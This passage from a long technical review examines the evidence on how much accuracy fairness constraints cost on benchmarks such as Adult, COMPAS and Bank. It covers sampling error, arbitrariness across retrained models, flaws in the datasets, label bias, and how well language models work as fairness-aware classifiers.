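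The gaps in the table are also averages over repeated runs, so positive and negative gaps can cancel. The standard deviation for equalized odds post-processing was 5 points, so a single run would often have missed equality by several points in either direction.

The methods rank differently on Adult with sex as the attribute. CAFP lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 84.6% to 84.3% and the average odds gap from 9.6 points to 0.8. Equalized odds post-processing reduced the gap to 0.2 points but lowered accuracy to 81.9%. Most of the average odds gap seems to have come from the model's direct use of sex, so deleting sex from the formula was nearly enough to close it. The demographic parity gap was still 11.6 points.

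### When the goal changes along with the constraint

Narla applied one threshold method, from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, in eight evaluations that drew on seven data sources. Five of them have figures for the loss of accuracy under demographic parity. On COMPAS and a census income dataset the loss was at most 3.5 points, and boosted trees on COMPAS even became slightly more accurate. On a medical survey it was between 7 and 13 points. The widest range was on a dataset of law students, where the label is passing the bar exam:

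| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 32.9 points | 1.0 point | 14.8 points |
| Random forest | 33.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Boosted trees | 34.2 points | 1.4 points | 15.9 points |

These three models started and ended with similar gaps, so strictness can't explain the difference. Parity itself can't have required a loss of 15 points of accuracy either. Predicting that everyone will pass would close the gap completely, and a model that seems to do this was 90.2% accurate on another version of the law school data, compared with an initial 91.3% for Narla's logistic regression.

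The likely cause is the switch to balanced accuracy described in the last section, which here leads the software to predict many more failures. The random forest probably avoided this because the software set the thresholds on the training data. Random forests fit their training data almost perfectly (Narla reports 99.6% and 100% on two other datasets), and when a model makes almost no mistakes, both goals lead to nearly the same thresholds.

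On a dataset of mathematics students, setting thresholds on the training data widened a random forest's gap between the sexes from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla set the thresholds on data held back from training, the gap fell to 0.7 points. For logistic regression and boosted trees, holding data back gave somewhat smaller improvements, perhaps because it left less data to train on.

A change of goal, from plain accuracy to balanced accuracy, also explains why the reject option lowered plain accuracy on Adult in Li and colleagues' study. With sex as the protected attribute, plain accuracy fell from 84.9% to 77.6%, but balanced accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.1%.

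The 90.2% law school model comes from *A Comprehensive Review and Benchmarking of Fairness-Aware Variants of Machine Learning Models* by Raftopoulos, Fazakis and colleagues (2025). They ran 12 fairness methods on seven datasets at default settings, and praised one, AdaFair, for having no gaps on Bank with 88.74% accuracy. But AdaFair had almost certainly learned to give everyone the same answer, because predicting that no client will subscribe gives the same accuracy on Bank, and AdaFair's 76.07% accuracy on Adult equals the share of people with low incomes in the full dataset.

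In their results, accuracy also depended heavily on the base model. On Adult, the reductions approach gave 86.6% accuracy with boosted trees and roughly 60% with naive Bayes, a simple model that treats the features as independent. Changing the fairness method in these comparisons never changed the accuracy of a reasonable base model by that much.

### Language models as classifiers

Li and colleagues mainly asked whether large language models could replace conventional methods. They turned each row of Adult, COMPAS and a credit card dataset into a sentence, and asked GPT-4o-mini for a prediction. They tested eight mitigation methods that varied the 16 labelled examples in the prompt, for instance by balancing the groups. They compared these with eight conventional methods, averaging each conventional method's results over four ordinary models.

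The conventional methods had 11% higher accuracy on average, in relative terms, and gaps between groups at most about half as large. Much of this difference existed before any mitigation. On COMPAS, the language model with no examples in the prompt was 64.3% accurate and the ordinary models 64.6%, but its rates of favourable predictions for the two racial groups differed by 61 percentage points, compared with 29 for the ordinary models.

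Training on all the data removed most of the accuracy difference. GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on the full COMPAS training set reached 67.5% accuracy, with a 43-point fairness gap. Combining fine-tuning with a conventional method that adjusts the training data could reduce the gap to 12 points, at about 66% accuracy. Across all tasks, fine-tuned models had significantly better predictive performance than conventional methods in 37.5% of comparisons, but were significantly fairer in none.

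Li and colleagues repeated the prompting experiment on Adult with stronger models, including GPT-5, and the conventional methods still performed better. This result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026, which are newer than any of those tested.

Earlier studies reported better results for language models, partly because their test sets had equal numbers of each group and outcome. Balancing the test set this way gives men and women the same base rate, which removes the part of the demographic parity gap caused by different base rates. Moving from a balanced test set to a natural one raised the average parity gap between men and women from 7.4 points to 16.2. The average odds gap, which compares men and women with the same income, hardly changed, from 7.8 to 8.1. Most of the increase in the parity gap therefore came from the change in test population.

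## Repeated training and sampling error

Most of the gaps reported so far come from one random split of the data into training and test sets, or from an average over a few splits. A different split would have given different gaps, because the model would have been trained and tested on different people.

### The margin of error on a test set

When a researcher measures a rate in two groups, the standard error of the gap between them is

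SE = √( pₐ(1 − pₐ)/nₐ + p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b )

where pₐ and p_b are the two rates and nₐ and n_b are the numbers of people behind them. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap.

Only people with no new arrest count towards a false positive rate. Zafar and colleagues' COMPAS test sets had 2,639 defendants, including about 757 Black and 640 white defendants with no new arrest. With false positive rates of 35% and 17%, the 18-point gap has a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval of about 13.5 to 22.5 points. The margin for the false negative gap is wider, at ±5.7 points, because only about 411 white defendants had a new arrest.

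The gap between Black and white defendants is clearly too large to be sampling error, but many differences between methods could be. Two models tested on the same people share some sampling error, so the margin of error for comparing them depends on how often their predictions disagree. If they disagree about a tenth of defendants, the margin is roughly 3.3 points for the difference between their false positive gaps and 1.2 points for the difference in accuracy. Zafar and colleagues' constraint on both error rates narrowed the false positive gap by 15 points, far more than chance would produce. It also lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, which is within the margin. The constraint left a 3-point false positive gap, compared with 6 points when only false positives were constrained, and that difference is also within the margin.

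The five random splits all draw on the same 5,278 defendants, which limits how much averaging over them can reduce sampling error. Even testing on all 5,278 would leave a margin of error of 3.2 points on the 18-point gap.

Very small gaps are even harder to interpret. Papers usually report the size of a gap without its sign, so chance errors in opposite directions do not cancel. On a test set of this size, a model with exactly equal false positive rates would show a gap of about 1.9 points on average.

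### Training the same model 101 times

The other source of uncertainty is the training sample. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied it by bootstrapping, which means drawing people at random from the training set, with repeats allowed, to make a new sample of the same size. They trained 101 models, each on its own bootstrap sample, and tested them all on the same people. They repeated this for ten train-test splits (five for the larger datasets). They used mainly logistic regression, decision trees and random forests, none with access to the sensitive attribute. The data included COMPAS, Adult, two credit datasets, newer census data from California, and mortgage applications in New York and Texas.

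Their main measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of these models agree about a given person. If B₀ of the B models predict the negative class and B₁ predict the positive class,

SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Suppose eight of ten models label a defendant low risk and two label the same defendant high risk. Self-consistency is then 1 − 32/90, or 0.64. It is 1 if all the models agree. If 101 models split 51 to 50, it is 0.495, and the defendant's label depends almost entirely on which model the court uses. The formula does not use the recorded outcome, so a defendant can have a self-consistency of 1 even if every model's prediction is wrong.

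With random forests on COMPAS, about half of defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. Logistic regression was more consistent, with an average of 0.88, but two logistic regressions trained on different samples would still disagree on average on 12% of defendants. In Kher and colleagues' data, closing the gap in high-risk predictions between Black and white defendants would require changing 10.4% of predictions. Retraining the model on a different sample, without any fairness constraint, can therefore change about as many predictions as enforcing demographic parity.

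Some of this instability probably comes from the number of features. Cooper and colleagues used a version of COMPAS with 404 columns for 6,167 defendants. Their model predicted correctly for a little over 70% of the people in its training data but 67% of new people, so it had fitted some noise in the training sample. Zafar and colleagues' model, which had five features, should vary less.

On Adult, with 97 columns and 30,162 people, logistic regression's predictions hardly varied. Only 1.8% of women and 4.4% of men fell below a self-consistency of 0.75, a level that requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree. On COMPAS, 23% of non-white and 22% of white defendants fell below it. Random forests were less stable on Adult, with 11% of women and 28% of men below 0.75. Adult was the only dataset on which Cooper and colleagues found a large difference between groups in how arbitrary the predictions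 were.

The paper proposes letting the 101 models vote and making no prediction when self-consistency is below 0.75. For logistic regression on COMPAS, this lowered the error rate from 33% to about 28%, but only among the roughly 77% of defendants who still got a prediction. It also widened the demographic parity gap from 14.5 to 18.7 percentage points. A second version, in which each of the 101 votes is the majority vote of 51 models, left out only 4% of defendants and had an error rate of about 31%. In both versions, someone else would have to decide the cases without a prediction.

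Cooper and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks are close to fair once a researcher accounts for arbitrariness, though Adult is one of two exceptions. They also find little evidence of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. If they are right, much of the research on these datasets has been correcting a very small disparity.

### Two points or 18?

For logistic regression on COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues report false positive rates of 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, a gap of 2.1 points. Zafar and colleagues found a gap of 18 points between Black and white defendants. Cooper and colleagues attribute the difference to variance, since most earlier studies examined only a few models. But both gaps are averages. The 2.1-point gap is averaged over individual models, before any voting or abstention, and the 18-point gap is averaged over five splits. Variance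 makes individual models differ from their average, so it cannot explain why the two averages are so far apart.

A group's error rate is a weighted average of its false positive and false negative rates, so it must lie between them. For non-white defendants, however, the published error rate is 33.0%, which is the sum of the published false positive rate (14.7%) and false negative rate (18.3%). The 14.7% and 18.3% must therefore be shares of the whole group, although the paper defines the false positive rate in the usual way, as a share of people with a negative outcome.

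The published rates of positive predictions can be used to convert these shares of all defendants into false positive rates in the usual sense, as shares of defendants with no new arrest. Among non-white defendants, 45.3% were predicted to be high-risk. Subtracting the false positives (14.7%) and adding the false negatives gives a base rate of 48.9%, so 51.1% had no new arrest. The false positive rate is therefore 14.7 / 51.1, or 28.8%. For white defendants, the base rate is 38.9%, close to the 39.1% in Zafar and colleagues' data, and the false positive rate is 20.6%. The gap between the two groups is then 8 percentage points instead of 2.

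The groups also differ, because about a fifth of the non-white defendants are not Black. Judging from the figures, roughly 37% of these defendants had a new arrest, close to the share for white defendants. If their false positive rate is also close to that of white defendants, the rate for Black defendants alone is about 32%, and the gap between Black and white defendants is about 11 percentage points.

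That leaves about 7 points unexplained. Both studies use a decision threshold of 0.5 and nearly the same defendants, so neither is a likely cause. The main remaining difference is in the features, since Zafar and colleagues' model used race and Cooper and colleagues' model did not. The size of race's effect is uncertain. In Arévalo and Oliva's experiment, a method equivalent to deleting race from a trained logistic regression narrowed the average odds gap by 7 points. But Kher and colleagues' logistic regression, which never used race, had a demographic parity gap of 26 points, almost as wide as in Zafar and colleagues' model. The hundreds of extra columns may therefore matter as much as the absence of race.

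The same conversion changes the results on other datasets. The table shows single logistic regressions, with gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means the second group has the higher rate.

| Dataset and groups | False positive gap, published | False positive gap, converted | False negative gap, published | False negative gap, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white and white | 2.1 | 8 | −2.4 | −16 |
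| Adult, men and women | 4.7 | 8 | 6.7 | −10 |
| New York mortgages, white and non-white | 0.2 | 16 | −3.0 | −5 |
| Taiwanese credit cards, men and women | 0.7 | 1 | 2.4 | 0 |

On Adult, the published figures suggest that the model more often misses men with high incomes. But after conversion, it misses 48% of the women with high incomes and 38% of the men. On the New York mortgages, a published gap of 0.2 points becomes 16 points. The model would approve 54% of the white applicants whom lenders turned down and 38% of the non-white ones. Only the credit card data still looks close to fair, because men and women in it default at similar rates.

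Voting did not remove these disparities. On COMPAS, the converted false positive gap was 8 points for single models, 9 for the first version of the voting method and 7 for the second. The converted false negative gap grew from 16 points for single models to 21 for the first version and 18 for the second. Cooper and colleagues did not constrain any of their models, so their experiments cannot show how much closing the gaps would reduce accuracy.

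Their warning about relying on one model still holds. They list the most extreme of 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS. After a rough conversion, the false positive gap ranges from about zero in some to about 23 points in another. A researcher who trained only one forest could report almost any gap in that range.

### Gaps that grow on new data

A model trained under a fairness constraint can satisfy it on the training data but violate it on new data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call this fairness overfitting and measure it as the fairness gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. They trained neural networks on COMPAS with no fairness method and with each of three penalties meant to narrow the demographic parity gap. All four approaches overfitted, most severely on small training sets. Some penalties slightly reduced the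 overfitting, while others increased it, sometimes doubling it. A developer who checks a constraint only on the training data may therefore be most overconfident about a model trained to be fair.

Laakom and colleagues also prove upper bounds on fairness overfitting. For demographic parity, one bound grows with how much the trained model reveals about the features and groups of its training examples, and with the factor

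1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)

where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. For a given total, the factor is smallest when the groups are equal. With 1,000 people, it is about five times as large for Bank's split between clients aged 25 to 60 and everyone else as it would be for an even split. This is a limit on how bad the problem can get and not a prediction, but it gives another reason to distrust small gaps on Bank. For equalized odds, the bound depends on the smallest combination of group and outcome, which can be far smaller than either group.

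A simple remedy based on the theory is to draw half of each training batch, the small set of examples used for each update of the network, from each group. With race as the attribute and 2,500 training examples, this lowered the demographic parity gap on new COMPAS defendants from 1.7 points to 0.5 when the network was trained with a penalty on that gap. With the prejudice remover, the gap fell only from 15.1 points to 14.2. The comparison does not include accuracy, so the smaller gaps may have come partly from less accurate predictions.

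A logistic regression with a few features has far fewer weights than these networks, so it is less able to memorise its training sample. For the same reason, fairness overfitting is probably milder in Zafar and colleagues' five-feature model than in a logistic regression with 404 columns.

### Tests for small groups

Auditors commonly compare a measured gap with a fixed limit, such as 10 points, regardless of the group's size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the limit with a statistical test of whether the gap could be zero. The test compares the rate of favourable predictions in a group with the rate among everyone else. It uses a confidence interval like the one at the start of this section if at least 30 people in the group and at least 30 outside it received each prediction, favourable and unfavourable.

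That interval is unreliable for smaller groups, so the test uses Bayesian inference instead. It starts from a flat prior, which in effect adds one imaginary person to each of the four combinations of group and prediction. It then draws many sets of rates that are plausible given the actual counts, calculates the gap for each, and keeps the middle 95% of the gaps. If zero lies outside that range, the test indicates a disparity.

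The method also shows when a group is too small to test. If 30% of the population gets an unfavourable prediction, at least six members of a group of ten must get one before the test detects a disadvantage. If half the population does, at least nine must. If 90% does, no group of fewer than 35 people can produce a significant result, even if every member gets the unfavourable prediction. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this range a "no-power zone". The COMPAS racial group with one test-set member, which Narla included when measuring gaps of up to 71 points, is well within it.

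Ferrara and colleagues audited boosted trees on 20 random splits of COMPAS and Adult, for every combination of race, age and sex. For one small COMPAS group, the gap exceeded the 10-point fairness limit in about half of the splits but was not statistically significant in any. For one large Adult group, the gap was under the limit but statistically significant. For another Adult group, the result of the significance test also varied between splits.

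A statistically significant gap may be too small to matter. With a third of Adult as the test set and about 20% of people predicted to have high incomes, a gap of only 1.4 percentage points between the rates for men and women would be significant. In a small group, a large and harmful gap may not be significant. Auditing many groups also produces false alarms. COMPAS has six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, which make 83 groups if combinations are included. If each group is tested at the 5% level, a perfectly fair model could fail about four tests by chance.

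### What more training runs cannot settle

Repeated training can show whether one method still outperforms another when the training sample changes, and which people's predictions depend on that sample. It cannot make up for having too few people in the dataset. Cooper and colleagues trained just over a million random forests on a German credit dataset with 690 usable rows, but still considered the results highly variable. Women's error rate averaged 28.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the runs. For COMPAS, they trained 100,100 logistic regressions, all on the same 6,167 defendants from one Florida county.

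A court also uses only one model to assess a defendant, and Cooper and colleagues point out that the average gap over many models may not match the gap of any one of them. The court would have to test that model on people who were not in its training data and report the interval around the result.

Retraining also cannot correct errors in the labels, because every new sample comes from the same records.

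## Audits of the datasets and of the outcomes they record

Checking whether a dataset's records are correct and measure what a researcher wants to predict requires going back to its source or comparing how different researchers have used it. Auditors of Adult and COMPAS have found that choices the datasets' creators made affect how much accuracy a model appears to lose under a fairness constraint. Other critics argue that the labels are biased, so the measured loss may not be real.

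### The income threshold in Adult

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the Adult dataset using the 1994 survey it came from. Adult's documentation does not say which of the survey's variables were used, and there were more than 400 candidates, so they matched one column at a time. They generally accepted a candidate only if every row of Adult had an exact counterpart in the survey, which worked for 13 of the 15 columns. Their version has 49,531 rows, 689 more than the original. It also includes each person's actual income, whereas Adult records only whether it was above $50,000.

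Adult's $50,000 income threshold was high for 1994. The median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A standard logistic regression on Adult correctly classifies 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Ding and colleagues call this atypical, since models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

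The high accuracy for women mostly reflects how few of them earned that much. Predicting a low income for every woman in the cleaned table is right 88.6% of the time, and the model adds only about 4 points. For men, the model's accuracy works out at about 81%, which is about 12 points higher than predicting a low income for every man. The model is about equally useful for both groups, since it removes about 36% of the baseline's errors for women and 40% for men.

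Because Ding and colleagues had actual incomes, they could vary the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000. At each value they trained boosted trees and applied three fairness methods, including the reductions approach and Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. Reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity lowered accuracy significantly more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000.

This is probably because the gap between groups can be larger when the income threshold is near the median. If almost nobody earns more than the threshold, both groups' rates of high income must be close to zero, and a fairness constraint has few predictions to change. The experiments used trees, but the same reasoning applies to logistic regression. The small accuracy losses reported for Adult come from predicting who is in the top quarter of earners, so a lender predicting whether applicants earn $25,000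 should expect a larger loss.

Moving the threshold also changed how the metrics relate to each other. When the reductions approach enforced demographic parity, the remaining equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, so few people were in the positive class that the confidence intervals for this gap were too wide to compare methods usefully.

### The census replacements

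Ding and colleagues also built five new prediction tasks, which Cruz and Hardt later used to compare methods. The data come from the American Community Survey, which about 3.5 million US households receive each year and are required by federal law to answer. The software package folktables produces each task for any state and any year from 2014 to 2018. The table gives the national results for 2018.

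| Prediction | Rows | Majority-class baseline | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance (under 65, low income) | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| Same address a year earlier (aged 18 to 35) | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| Employed | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

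The new income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can substitute for Adult. Incomes above that threshold were more common by 2018, so the classes are more balanced. Logistic regression beats the baseline by 14 points on the new task, compared with about 10 on Adult.

Two of the other tasks are poor tests for logistic regression because, as on Bank, the model barely improves on the baseline. It gains only 0.1 points on the moving-house task and 1.1 points on the commuting task. Boosted trees gain 8.7 points on the commuting task, so the features carry information that logistic regression misses.

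In the new data, Ding and colleagues found that both the disparities and the effects of fairness methods varied greatly between states. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall. Disparities were steadier over time than accuracy was, and larger datasets did not necessarily reduce them. An accuracy loss measured in Broward County may therefore be a poor guide to the loss in another county, even with the same model and constraint.

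### The two-year error in COMPAS

ProPublica collected criminal records up to April 1, 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if the county had scored them by April 1, 2014. The economist Matias Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had applied this cut-off only to people with no new arrest. If the county scored 100 people in June 2014 and the police soon arrested 30 of them again, the file would include those 30 and leave out the other 70. The file contains 998 people scored after the cut-off, all of whom have a new arrest.

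Removing them changes some figures a great deal and others hardly at all.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Base rate, everyone | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Base rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Base rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Precision of a high score | 61% | 52% |
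| Accuracy of the commercial score | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of predicting no new arrest for everyone | 54.9% | 63.8% |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it covers only people with no new arrest and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate stays almost the same, because 62% of the extra people had high scores, compared with 63% of the other rearrested people. ProPublica's main finding about error rates therefore still holds. The correction does change the figures that matter most to the other side of the dispute, with the share of high scores that were wrong rising from 39% to 48%. Barenstein points out that neither Northpointe nor the academics who defended the score noticed the mistake.

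The correction also does not reduce the conflict between the metrics. The base rates of Black and white defendants still differ by about 13 percentage points, so a score calibrated within both groups would still have unequal error rates.

The last two rows of the table matter most for the trade-off. In ProPublica's file, the commercial score is about 10 points more accurate than predicting no new arrest for everyone, but in the corrected file the margin is only about 2 points. The score's balanced accuracy is 65% in both files, so it is no worse at separating the two outcomes. The margin shrinks because the baseline is much more accurate in the corrected file.

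Zafar and colleagues' base rates are inflated in the same way. If the error added the same share of rearrested people to their 5,278 defendants, correcting it would raise the baseline from 53% to about 62%. With unchanged error rates, their logistic regression would be about 68% accurate, a gain of 6 points over the baseline instead of 14. The 0.7 points it lost under the constraint on both error rates would then be about 12% of the gain instead of 5%. A model retrained on the corrected data might do somewhat better, but the gain would probably still be smaller and the fairness constraint would remove a larger share of it.

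Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) raise a broader objection in *It's COMPASlicated*, which correcting the file would not answer. They argue that risk assessment datasets contain many measurement errors and biases, and that judges have discretion, so a score does not determine what happens to a defendant. A method that looks fairer on COMPAS may therefore not make a court's decisions fairer. They also warn that researchers who copy earlier experiments adopt the value judgements in them without examining them. Researchers can still use COMPAS to show that one method loses more accuracy than another on the same table, but the objection is a reason not to treat either loss as an estimate of the accuracy a court would lose.

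### What papers leave out

Even a correct file can give different results if researchers prepare it differently. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed 280 experiments in 142 publications. Of the 262 experiments that made predictions, they could not identify the label in 16% and the sensitive attribute in 9%, and in half they could not identify the features or had to guess them. Only 39% of the 280 experiments came with source code.

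The 59 publications whose handling of race in COMPAS could be determined used eight different approaches. Only one publication kept all six racial categories. Another 38 dropped some groups and 20 merged them, and 53 of the 59 ended up with two groups. Restricting the data to Black and white defendants, as Zafar and colleagues did, is thus common, and the results provide no evidence about the people left out. In a more basic mistake, ten of 22 publications using a German credit dataset reported taking applicants' sex from a column that does not contain enough information to determine it.

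Bank has received less scrutiny. Fabris and colleagues cite detailed studies of the flaws in Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, but none of Bank. Simson and colleagues call it understudied, and their audit covers how researchers use the dataset, not whether its records are correct. Across nine papers, they found seven ways of preparing it, which differed in the version of the dataset, the sensitive attribute (age, job or marital status) and how ages were split into two groups.

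To measure the effect, they trained 13 models, including a logistic regression, on each of the seven versions and ranked them. The models' order by predictive performance was usually similar on any two versions, with an average rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For the equalized odds gap, the average correlation was 0.04. One model was the second-fairest on one version and the second-least fair on another. Rankings of methods designed for fairness were also unstable. A claim that one method is fairer than another "on Bank" therefore means little unless the paper describes how the data was prepared.

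One of the features in the Bank dataset is the length of the sales call, which a bank does not know when it is deciding whom to phone. The bank could not make that decision using a model whose accuracy depends on this feature.

A similar problem probably explains how the neural network of Rahman and colleagues reached 96.6% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with the usual 67%. They use the usual label, reoffending within two years, but do not list the features. ProPublica's file has a second outcome column that marks any new arrest during the whole study. By Barenstein's count, the two columns differ for only 220 of the 7,214 people, so a model that copied the second column would be 97.0% accurate. The similar accuracy suggests, but does not prove, that the network had access to that column.

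If this is a mistake, it would also distort the trade-off, because a model that is given the outcome for almost everyone can't show how much accuracy a constraint would take from a model that has to predict it. One of the paper's penalties raised the ratio of the two racial groups' average predictions from no more than about 0.64 to 0.95, while accuracy fell only to 96.1%. A reader who didn't know the usual accuracy on COMPAS might conclude that getting close to parity on that dataset lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

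### If the label is biased

Label bias is a deeper problem than incomplete or misused labels. It occurs when the recorded outcome reflects the outcome of interest more accurately for one group than for another. Arrest records have this bias if the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. In each, 40 people have long criminal records and 60 have short ones. The numbers with a recorded new arrest are:

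| | Long record (40 people) | Short record (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 10 |
| Group B | 15 | 5 |

The most accurate model predicts a new arrest only for people in group A with long records, because they are the only people sharing a group and record length of whom more than half are arrested again. It is right for 160 of the 200 people, or 80%. To make the rate of high-risk predictions the same in both groups, a developer can also label the 40 people in group B with long records as high risk. Of these new predictions, 15 are right and 25 are wrong, so accuracy falls to 75%.

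Suppose the two groups behaved identically, but the police caught every reoffender in group A and only half of those in group B. Then 30 people with long records in group B reoffended, of whom 15 were caught, and ten with short records, of whom five were. Alternatively, suppose the police caught every reoffender in both groups.

| | Measured accuracy | True accuracy if police missed half of group B's reoffenders | True accuracy if police missed nobody |
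|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Equal rates of high-risk predictions | 75% | 80% | 75% |

In the first case, the constraint lowers measured accuracy by 5 points but raises true accuracy by 10. In the second, it lowers both by 5 points. The recorded data are the same in both cases, so no analysis of the dataset alone can show which one is real. The constrained model has higher true accuracy if more than five of the 25 people in group B with long records and no recorded arrest reoffended, but counting them would require information the police did not have.

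When labels are biased, whether parity improves true accuracy also depends on how the model reaches parity. If the model instead labeled everyone in both groups low risk, measured accuracy would be 70%, and true accuracy in the first case would be only 60%, which is lower than with no constraint.

### Simulations, a proof and a dataset with two labels

Wick and colleagues call the trade-off between accuracy and fairness a false notion, and tested this by simulation. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), they added increasing amounts of label bias and selection bias to data, then scored the resulting models against both the fair and the biased versions of the data. Selection bias means that some people are less likely than others to enter the data.

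Their results supported their position on label bias, but they acknowledged that nearly all the fairness-aware models "succumb to selection bias". The exception was a semi-supervised model, which also learns from records without labels. Its performance and fairness stayed constant. Simulations like these show that accuracy and fairness can improve together when the constraint happens to correct a bias in the labels. They do not show whether a real dataset has that kind of bias.

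In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019), Dutta and colleagues explain theoretically how the trade-off can arise. They measure how well a classifier separates positives from negatives with the Chernoff exponent, which is higher when the probability of error is lower. In the recorded data, positives and negatives may be easier to separate in one group than in the other. Making the groups' error rates equal can then mean moving the easier group's threshold away from its best value, which lowers accuracy.

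They prove, however, that there are always "ideal" distributions of features and outcomes on which a classifier can be both fair and as accurate as possible. The same classifier can therefore show a trade-off on the recorded data and none on the ideal data. But the proof does not show that defendants' real behaviour follows one of these distributions, and because it works for any recorded data, it would apply equally to a dataset with perfect labels. Anyone who relies on it for COMPAS still has to show that the ideal distribution is the true one.

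A direct test requires data with both biased and unbiased labels, which is rare. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, uses a dataset on school performance that has both. The researchers trained models on the biased labels and averaged the results over five random splits. When fairness increased, accuracy fell as usual on the biased test labels but rose on the unbiased ones. Methods with a better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased labels, so choosing a method by its accuracy on the biased labels would have picked the wrong one.

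This is the best evidence that the effect occurs in real people's records as well as in simulations, but it comes from a single dataset where the researchers already knew which label was biased. COMPAS has no such second label.

### The 2026 reanalysis of COMPAS

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that a fairness constraint on COMPAS need not make predictions of reoffending less accurate, because it can correct for racial bias in arrests. They support this with an estimate of bias in the commercial scores, a set of constrained models, and a review of research on policing.

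For the first part, they used 60,789 rows of COMPAS scores. Each of the three scales (failure to appear, reoffending and violence) accounts for a third of the rows, so there were about 20,000 assessments. They compared Black people with otherwise similar people using reweighting, matching and a causal forest, which estimates an effect by combining many decision trees. Black people's risk scores were an estimated 12% to 19% higher. The article describes the comparison as controlling for criminal history, but its list of variables has no count of prior offences. Part of the estimated gap could therefore reflect differences in criminal records.

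They also report that a logistic regression makes the disparity worse. The ratio of the lower group's high-risk rate to the higher group's fell from 0.48 in the original scores to 0.38 in the model's predictions. They attribute the increased disparity to training the model for accuracy on a biased label. A simpler explanation is that any yes-or-no threshold can widen a gap, as it did for Zafar and colleagues' model. This can happen even with unbiased labels.

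For the second part, they used the grid search version of the reductions approach to train a series of models to predict whether a person's COMPAS score was high or low, not whether the person was arrested again. The model closest to demographic parity matched the score for only 52.5% of Black people, down from 76.0%, and for 78.2% of others, down from 81.9%. These drops mean that the model reproduces a commercial product's scores less well, which is not a problem.

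The more relevant test compares the models' predictions with actual arrests, using data corrected for the two-year error. The article gives the counts for 1,244 people but not the accuracy, which can be calculated from them.

| | Unconstrained model | Demographic parity model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled low risk, Black people | 65% | 98% |
| Labelled low risk, others | 87% | 99% |
| New arrest, labelled low risk | 231 | 421 |
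| No new arrest, labelled high risk | 90 | 3 |
| Accuracy on new arrests | 74.2% | 65.9% |

(The article defines a positive prediction as high risk in one place and as low risk in another. Only the second definition fits these counts.)

The parity model reached parity by labelling almost everyone low risk. It is 1.4 points more accurate than a rule that labels everyone low risk, while the unconstrained model is 9.6 points more accurate than that rule. Measured against the recorded labels, the constraint therefore removed about 86% of the unconstrained model's gain over that rule.

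Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that a new arrest is the wrong measure. They cite a meta-analysis in which Black suspects were more likely than white suspects to be arrested, and estimates that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but 12.5% of illegal drug users. They add that judges care about violent crime, while the label includes minor offences. They concede that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, and that a fairness constraint could correct too much or too little. They conclude that the constraint does not reduce public safety if it corrects by no more than the bias in arrests.

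The counts show how large that bias would have to be for the parity model to be more accurate about reoffending. If the parity model moved nobody from low to high risk relative to the unconstrained model, it moved 277 people from high to low, of whom 190 had a new arrest and 87 did not. It is more accurate only if more than half of the 277 did not reoffend. Even if none of the 87 reoffended, at least 52 of the 190 who were arrested, or 27%, would have to be innocent of any new offence. Each undetected reoffender among the 87 would raise that minimum by one.

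The evidence about drug arrests does not support a figure like that, because it mostly concerns white drug users whom the police never caught. If the label is biased because it misses white offenders, the correction is to rate more white defendants as high risk, as in the example of the two groups, but the parity model did the opposite. Label bias can therefore be large without making this model more accurate.

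The point about violent crime is stronger, but it is an argument against using accuracy as a measure at all. If one defendant in ten went on to commit a violent offence, labelling everybody low risk would be 90% accurate. A court might reasonably decide that detention is harmful enough to detain almost nobody, but it would not need a fairness constraint or a model to decide that.

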